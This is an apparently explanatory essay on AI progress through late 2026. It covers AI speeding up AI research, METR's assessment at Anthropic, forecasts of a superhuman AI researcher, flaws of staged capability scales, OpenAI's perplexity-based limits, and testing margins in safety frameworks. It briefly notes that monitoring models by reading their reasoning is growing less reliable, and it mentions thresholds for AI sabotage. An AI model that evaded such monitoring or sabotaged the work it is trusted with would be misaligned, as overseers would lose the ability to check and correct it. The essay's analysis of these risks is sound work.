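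Finally, companies may deliberately slow down because they doubt that people can monitor AI systems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects such doubts to hold back AI progress more and more. Companies now check models for misbehaviour partly by reading their written reasoning, and he says this method is becoming less reliable. How much these doubts slow the loop depends on how cautious companies are, so no estimate of *r* can account for it.

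### How much of the research AI does

The best public evidence comes from the AI companies. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

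Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on it. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of progress would be a mistake.

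Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

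A more open-ended test involved using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between how well the weak model did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

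The hardest part of research to automate may be deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51 percent of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64 percent.

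People had done badly at those moments. At 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. On these figures, following Mythos Preview at every step would beat following the researcher only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor, which seems unlikely at a leading AI company. *TasteVal*, which compared whole attempts at a task and tested a later model, gives a much more favourable picture of AI judgement. The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the gap is real improvement since April.

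Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. If the heaviest users gain the most, research could speed up considerably as their colleagues learn to work the same way, even without a better model.

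OpenAI believes it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Several teams have saved time by ending their office hours for technical problems, because agents now solve most of those problems. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers hand over very little high-level planning, such as deciding what the company should investigate.

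### Does more work mean faster progress?

Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, argues that a laboratory can delegate tasks to AI without automating the research process or speeding up progress. The process also includes deciding which tasks are worth doing, checking the results and fitting them together. A laboratory that hands over 90 percent of its tasks may find that the remaining 10 percent took most of the time, or that checking AI's work creates new tasks for people, as with Anthropic's crowded code reviews.

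Staff reports are a poor way to settle this question. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the fourfold figure very unlikely if it means that AI helps the company as much as if all its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing.

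By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Newer models do appear to speed programmers up, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses.

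A real speedup in individuals' work also produces a smaller speedup in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI made engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress became only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work that goes into better algorithms, which also depend on computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

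METR's investigation at Anthropic is the strongest answer to Narayanan because it measured how fast the models improved rather than how many tasks AI had taken over. Anthropic's scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Zvi notes that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

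The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress at the time, which would make its recent improvement look too fast and considerably weaken the case for a loop. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would not considerably weaken that case.

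METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with METR that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know by how much.

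Ramez Naam asks where the intelligence explosion is. In his data on OpenAI's internal work, progress fell well short of METR's trend between June and October 2026, which counts against the view that an explosion has begun. If AI were already rapidly speeding up AI research, OpenAI's internal work is one of the first places the effect should be visible, because the models would be getting better at the work that produces their successors.

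Four months is a short time, and ordinary work contains obstacles that have little to do with a model's ability. Naam's evidence is also about OpenAI and METR's is about Anthropic, so both could be right. But the objection exposes a weakness in the benchmark evidence. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can check, and Pachocki himself writes that current methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. AI research needs both, so a loop that improves only the easily measured abilities will eventually be limited by the others.

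Even a real doubling in the pace of progress would not show that *r* is above 1. Research can accelerate simply because researchers hand over more of the work to AI each month, and that source of acceleration runs out when nothing is left to hand over. The simple model applies in full only after that. Progress might double in pace during automation and then slow with each doubling of efficiency, or it might continue to accelerate. The data from 2026 cannot show which will happen, because no company has yet automated all of its research.

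### What each side expects in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts because of METR's findings. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Their forecasts focus on a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

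In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Using METR's figures, which had the pace of progress doubling and AI accounting for 80 percent of the speedup, they calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Under their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent.

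A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is much larger than it looks beside the fourfold or twelvefold gains that employees report for themselves. If algorithms account for 70 percent of progress and AI does nothing for the other 30 percent, algorithmic progress has to double for overall progress to speed up 1.7-fold.

The group tried several methods of predicting when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

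| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
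| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from one company and the earliest date assumes that METR's central estimate is right. If the true speed-up were 1.4, as in METR's calculation with all developers, and AI caused the same 80 percent of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, so it gives little reason to bring a forecast forward by a year or more. When Lifland and colleagues also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, their model gave later dates because it implied slower growth since then.

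But several of the methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their estimates could also be too conservative. The group's record suggests no strong tendency to be too early or too late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. By November, though, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

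The companies make less specific predictions. Anthropic expects that, if the trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a skilled person weeks. It thinks AI will most likely do most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. It considers a stall unlikely but does not rule it out. In its third scenario, full recursive self-improvement, the supply of computing power and the speed of finding more efficient methods would determine how fast AI improved. Even then, the company points out, nobody could find out sooner what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows, so a leap in AI capability need not bring an equal leap outside the laboratory.

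According to Kahn, OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions and need less human supervision. Based on unpublished results, Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thinks systems in the next few years will probably bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023 and will increasingly drive their own development. His "jumps" are differences between model generations several years apart, so they do not imply a discontinuity. Progress at today's speed would also be compatible with an *r* close to 1.

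Pachocki's essay gives another reason to take the forecast seriously. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but it gives priority to automating AI research and safety work. Many of the year's most famous results were in mathematics, even though that was not OpenAI's top priority.

If Narayanan is right, companies should report in 2027 that AI does a much larger share of their tasks, but research should speed up a good deal less, and people should still decide what to investigate, which results to trust and when to release a model. Naam's evidence suggests that models will continue to do worse at ordinary work inside AI companies than benchmark trends imply. Both views allow AI research to speed up. A steady pace of one and a half or two times the historical rate would be consistent with Narayanan's view, provided that people remained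 essential to the process.

If METR's doubled pace holds steady, 2027 will bring two years of progress at the old rate. Someone who looked only in January and December would see a discontinuity of one year, far below AI Impacts' cutoff but large enough to upset plans based on the old trend. If AI's contributions to AI research were making progress accelerate further, the second half of the year would bring more progress than the first, and the difference would appear in internal models before released ones. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities is how much AI speeds up AI research. They want companies to measure it in a standard form that they could share if necessary, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be much less reliable.

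## How staged scales misstate the speed of progress

A staged scale ranks AI systems much as a list of finishers ranks runners in a race. The list gives the runners' order but not their times, so the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second and everyone else by ten minutes. Similarly, nobody knows how the distance from level 2 to level 3 on OpenAI's scale compares with the distance from level 3 to level 4. Progress of one level a year could therefore be steady, slowing down or speeding up.

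### Steady progress that looks like a leap

Suppose an index of AI capability starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year, and the levels of a staged scale begin at 10, 20, 60, 65 and 70 points.

| Level | Begins at | Year AI reaches it | Wait since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 1 | |
| 2 | 20 points | 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 60 points | 6 | 4 years |
| 4 | 65 points | 6.5 | 6 months |
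| 5 | 70 points | 7 | 6 months |

Someone who followed only the levels would see two new levels reached quickly, then none for four years, then three within twelve months. They might write in year 5 that AI had hit a wall and in year 7 that it had taken off, even though the index rose by the same 10 points in each of those years. More than half of all the progress took place during the apparent stall.

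A developer can also seem to skip a level. If one release scores 58 and the next scores 66, its public models go straight from level 2 to level 4. At the usual pace, gaining those 8 points takes just under ten months, so if the releases are that far apart, there is no discontinuity. The company's best internal model would have spent six of those months at level 3, but the public would never have seen it. OpenAI could therefore skip levels in the way Sharon Goldman imagined without a breakthrough.

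The same scale can hide a real leap. Suppose an invention takes AI from 22 points to 58 in a single month. That is a discontinuity of about three and a half years at the old rate of progress, but AI is at level 2 both before and after. If steady progress then resumes, AI will reach level 3 about two months later, level 4 after eight months and level 5 after fourteen. People would notice a leap well after it happened, and they would probably credit it to the models that reached the new levels.

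Measurement errors are most likely to put a system at the wrong level where the levels are close together. If scores can be off by 3 points either way, a system whose true score is 62 may score anywhere from 59 to 65, which covers levels 2, 3 and 4, while a system whose true score is 40 will always score within level 2.

The example assumes that every point on the index is worth the same, which can't be guaranteed for any real measure of AI. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6 at about twelve. That step was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was only a little more than one doubling, whereas getting from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 took more than six. A continuous measure therefore can't settle how big an advance was either, but it does record advances between levels, and readers can see the unit and argue about it.

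### Discoveries before dependable agents

OpenAI's scale lists agents at level 3 and innovators at level 4, so one would expect AI to become good at acting on its own before it makes discoveries. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, while its reliability as an agent was still in doubt.

When AI reached level 4 depends on how the level is worded. If it means AI that "can aid in invention", as Axios relayed it, AI may have been there by early 2025. *The Order We Assumed* (Zinner, 2026) describes a test from that time of Google's AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents. Microbiologists asked it why one family of mobile genetic elements turns up in so many species of bacteria, a question they had already answered but not yet published on. The system's top suggestion matched their answer, and a lower-ranked one was an idea they had not considered and went on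 to investigate. Only about seven months earlier, OpenAI had told its staff that it was at level 1. If level 4 instead means AI that comes up with innovations of its own, as Bloomberg reported, the mathematical results of 2026 are a better candidate.

Agents were doing much worse at ordinary office work. *All articles*, a collection of reports by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which models must sort through thousands of messy files, balance conflicting demands and produce complex documents. In June 2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50 percent. Newer models had not clearly solved the problem by November, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None of the six, which included the top two models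 on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Meeting every criterion is a harsh test. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 84 percent of the time would meet all 20 on only about 3 percent of tasks. Much of its work might still be useful to someone willing to correct it, but an agent that acts alone for several days has nobody to correct its mistakes.

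Discovery can require less reliability than acting on someone's behalf. A system looking for a proof can fail many times, as long as it succeeds once and a computer can identify the success. An agent that succeeded on only 3 percent of its tasks would fail 97 of every 100 customers. Mistakes also do more harm when a system acts in the world. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a researcher debating Ajeya Cotra said tools that research a question and write a report had proved more useful than agents that shop online. The researcher's group was trying to measure reliability separately from capability.

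One can still argue that AI had reached level 3. Bloomberg described an agent as a system that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, and OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or more than three and a half days. Agents came first if doing this once on a problem with a checkable answer is enough, but they haven't arrived if an agent must also be dependable at everyday work. OpenAI has not published a test that would decide between the two readings.

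So in late 2026, AI could be rated level 2, 3 or 4. A strict judge, who requires a system to satisfy every lower level first and agents to be dependable, would say level 2. A lenient judge, who picks the highest description that fits, would say level 4. If agents became dependable next spring, the strict judge would report a leap of two levels and the lenient judge would report no change.

Each level also covers several abilities. Innovation, for example, involves reproducing earlier results, running experiments and choosing which questions to ask. Anthropic notes that AI systems reproduced research results on one benchmark about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. People still set most research goals, however. Any single date for the arrival of AI innovators will therefore be too early for some of these abilities and too late for others.

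### Are they levels at all?

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, objected to OpenAI's scale as soon as Bloomberg reported it in 2024. He argued that its five levels describe different applications of AI, or different outcomes, and that nobody had shown they would arrive in the listed order. Many people can do work for someone else without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate. Grocery stores and taxi companies often employ nobody with a doctorate, so AI might run a simple organisation before it could innovate. Manheim also thought it unclear whether AI would become good at innovating before or after it could work independently for days.

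Manheim also objected to Bloomberg's description of the scale as measuring progress toward human-level AI, because he thought several of the levels arguably describe superintelligence. A machine that reasons as well as someone with a doctorate does so far faster than any person, and a group of AI systems that does the work of an organisation can do more than any individual. He suspected that the levels were mainly marketing, meant to suggest that OpenAI's progress would be predictable.

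The events of 2026 support his doubts about levels 3 and 4, but the rest of the order is less arbitrary than he suggests. OpenAI's products at first roughly followed it, from ChatGPT to the reasoning models and then to o3, which could use tools while it reasoned. Running even a grocery store involves ordering stock, paying suppliers and dealing with problems day after day, so an AI system that ran one would have to be a capable agent. But it wouldn't have to invent anything, and there is no obvious reason to put innovation between agents and organizations.

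Zinner thinks forecasters often assume that AI must do research in the same order people do. He includes his own newsletter, whose February forecast of a path to AGI treated some milestones as prerequisites for others. Mathematicians, for example, normally accept a proof only after someone has written it out for others to read. But a computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had written a conventional version, and the mathematician who guided the work admitted having little mastery of one of the fields it used.

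Rating each ability separately would avoid some of this trouble. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a scale for AI's language skills that covers several dimensions, each running from rudimentary to sophisticated, so a strength in one need not hide a weakness in another. But the OECD warns that AI's level may change when researchers make the tests harder. A system that had not become any worse could then drop a level, which would look like a setback in AI.

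### What levels are good for

Hardly anyone outside the field knows what a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means, but most can understand "systems that can take actions". A journalist can explain five such descriptions in a paragraph, and readers can then disagree about whether a new product fits one.

Many decisions also need a threshold. The person in a self-driving car has to know whether it is safe to look away from the road, and an automation score of 2.7 would not help. Similarly, an employer may need to know whether an AI agent can work unsupervised. A threshold is useful for these decisions even if a car just above it drives only slightly better than one just below. People go wrong when they treat the thresholds as milestones and use them to estimate how fast AI is progressing.

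Levels also give researchers a shared vocabulary. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* argues that discussions of AI risk need a clear way to refer to different levels of capability, and proposes defining them by how much AI speeds up the labour of AI research. AI provides a fivefold acceleration if it would help a company as much as having its employees work five times faster, assuming the company spends as much on computing for AI assistance as on salaries. Research itself would speed up by less, because it also needs computing power for experiments.

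Levels defined this way have known distances between them. If one level began at a threefold acceleration and the next at tenfold, a company at eightfold could report that number as well as its level. But the acceleration is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff have estimated their own gains at twelvefold, and METR considers those estimates very weak evidence.

### How Claude came to lead 26 percent of the work

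Anthropic uses a staged scale to track how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its descriptions are far too vague to describe work at an AI company, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how much current AI automates each one.

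| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing |
| 1: Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4: Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

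Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and invited corrections. It also warned that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they have learned, but AI systems may communicate in other ways. A list of tasks that people do now could then miss most of what mattered.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a prototype index that applies these levels to the company's own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

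Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate internal records of its work, including Slack messages and other documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that AI may be a poor judge of work done by AI. Raters must also judge when "large chunks" of a task become "most" of it, which is the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

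The share of work at level 4 rose at least 26-fold in six months. That looks explosive, but steady progress could produce it. Suppose each piece of work has a hidden automation score, the scores form a bell curve, and Claude leads whatever lies above a fixed line. For the share above the line to go from 1 to 26 percent, the whole curve has to move up by about 1.7 standard deviations. If it moves by the same amount every six months, the shares look like this:

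| Date | Share of work that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 0.003% |
| February 2026 | 1% |
| August 2026 | 26% |
| February 2027 | 85% |
| August 2027 | 99.7% |

The last two rows cover dates after 2026 and rest on an assumed bell curve, so they are not a forecast. But they show how steady progress can look like no progress, then a sudden leap, then no progress again, as the bulk of the work crosses the threshold. Other assumptions give quite different results. A straight line through the figures for February and August 2026 would reach 100 percent in early 2028, while an exponential curve through them would have reached it by mid-November 2026. Two points on such a scale are a poor basis for predicting when AI will lead all the research.

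The ratings could also be too generous or too strict. In the same model, shifting the line by 0.3 standard deviations in either direction would change August's figure from 26 percent to 17 or 37 percent. It would raise February's figure to only about 2 percent, so an error of that size can't explain the whole increase.

A change in the work being counted could explain more of the increase. If an index counts each piece of work equally and Claude leads 1 of 100 pieces, adding 34 small jobs that Claude also leads raises its share to 26 percent, with no change in the other 99 pieces. Anthropic has been giving Claude work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as the 800 fixes described earlier, so some of the increase may come from that.

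METR's investigation found a less dramatic change at the same company, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The two findings are compatible. If Claude led 26 percent of the work, measured in hours, and that share took people no time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from the much larger share on which Claude collaborated. Most of that work was at level 3, where Claude could become far more useful without changing the level 4 figure.

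The zero at level 5 is just as hard to interpret, because the work closest to full automation may be just below the level 5 threshold or far from it. Evidence from inside the company is more informative. The Indian Express reports that METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". If that happens, the share at level 5 might rise from zero to a large number in a few months, as the share at level 4 did. Again, the rise alone would not prove a leap.

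### Pachocki's smooth measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure with no levels, and to agree on limits based partly on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Pachocki thinks AI could help discover much better training methods as soon as 2027, and that safety and monitoring work might not keep up.

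A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gives the correct next three tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 percent, its log-perplexity is about 1.03 and its perplexity about 2.8. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between about 2.8 equally likely options. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a log-perplexity of zero.

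Pachocki reported scores on OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of the training data. The last column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What appeared around this score | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| A recent model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
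| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown | about 50% |

A measure like this records progress that a staged scale would miss. A company could also use scaling laws to estimate where its next model would fall before paying to train it. Other developers can report the same measure. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

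Microsoft could make that comparison because it splits text into tokens the same way as OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. Their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are 0.9 and 1.0, which differ by more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would remove this problem. Developers would still need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

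Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step improves a model drastically without improving its score. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity, although almost three years separated them. METR estimates that the length of task OpenAI's best model could do grew about a hundredfold over that period. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

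Equal drops in perplexity also represent different amounts of progress. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so the curve could flatten just as models were improving fastest.

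A limit would turn this smooth measure back into a staged scale. Suppose developers agreed not to go below 0.70 until they had a better way to monitor AI than reading its written reasoning. The agreement would allow a model at 0.71 but not one at 0.69, though the two might be almost identical. A developer could go from 0.76 to 0.71 without breaking the agreement, no matter what new abilities its models gained. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a number or a date for the first limit.

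The choice of number would be partly a guess, because perplexity doesn't indicate which abilities will appear. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities in his table would appear at those scores, and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted them. Perplexity and abilities may also be less closely linked than the table suggests. OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems after an upgrade to a score of 0.76, but thezvi observes that many things about the models were improving at the same time.

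Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not yet be testing for them. A company that stopped at 0.71 might do so just before its model gained a dangerous ability or well after, and would have to test the model to find out.

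## Safety thresholds when capability can jump

Perplexity can't show which dangerous abilities a model has, so AI companies' safety frameworks rely on tests for particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The safeguards required at each threshold take time to build, so the company needs some warning before a model reaches it. If a model goes from harmless to dangerous between two tests, the company will get that warning only after it already has the dangerous model.

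### Three frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and for the automation of research. A model passes the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of weapon. It passes the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how. For the lower threshold, Anthropic filters dangerous requests, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and guards the model's weights against theft.

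OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels below some of them. Under the current version, 3.1, the tracked levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

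Anthropic's framework has changed the most. The 2023 version listed the controls required at each level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development if it could not put those controls in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now sets out what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It found lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it instead asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk from those models is low.

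### How large a margin?

Suppose a developer scores its models on an index, knows which score is dangerous, and starts preparing safeguards when a model comes within a certain margin of that score. In the worst case, today's model is just outside the margin and the next test is *T* months away. If capability grows by *g* points a month, ordinary progress will add *gT* points before that test. If the largest plausible jump is *J* points, the developer will get its warning in time only if

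margin > *gT* + *J*

Safeguards that take *L* months to build require a larger margin, *g*(*T* + *L*) + *J*.

Claude Mythos Preview can serve as a worked example. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts it at about 161 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, at about 153. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 15.5 points a year, or 1.3 a month, so the expected gain was 2.6 points instead of 8. If the other 5.4 points were a one-time jump, *g* is 1.3 and *J* should be at least 5.4.

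Mythos Preview may instead have been part of a faster trend. Anthropic's scores also fit a rise of 28.8 points a year, or 2.4 a month, since Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, ordinary progress would explain 4.8 of the 8 points, and *J* would be 3.2.

| Time between tests | Margin needed if Mythos was a jump | Margin needed if progress sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 3 months | 9.3 points | 10.4 points |
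| 6 months | 13.2 points | 17.6 points |

More frequent tests reduce *gT* but don't change *J*. With monthly tests, a developer who thinks Mythos was a jump needs most of the margin for another jump like it. With tests every six months, the rate of progress matters more. If safeguards take three months to build, a developer who tests every three months needs the margins in the six-month row.

The table's inputs are hard to obtain. *J* comes from the largest jump in a short record, and the next one may be larger. Nobody knows the dangerous score, because a general index doesn't show when a particular ability will appear. A developer can test for the ability directly, but scores on such tests may stay near zero until shortly before a model masters the task. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models.

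### The intervals that companies chose

Early frameworks defined the interval between tests by growth in effective compute. The table converts these intervals into months, assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Google DeepMind's researchers estimate.

| Company | Early rule | Longest gap at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Test after every doubling | 3.6 months |
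| Anthropic, 2023 | Test after every fourfold increase | 7.2 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Test after every sixfold increase | 9.3 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic later extended its interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

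Anthropic's early policy also included a sixfold buffer in effective compute. With a test after every fourfold increase, that left room for a 1.5-fold jump, or about two months of progress. If Mythos Preview was a jump, it equaled about four months of progress, or roughly a 2.2-fold increase. If such a jump had come just before a test was due, the total increase since the last test would have been nearly ninefold (4 × 2.2), which exceeds the buffer.

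The company had already given up the buffer. In a public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were never designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no technique that could predict buffers with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered this safe for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The October 2024 revision therefore replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates.

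Unlike a calendar schedule, a rule based on effective compute brings tests forward when progress speeds up, so *gT* stays the same. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its models may improve twice as much in that time as they used to. To compensate, it promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

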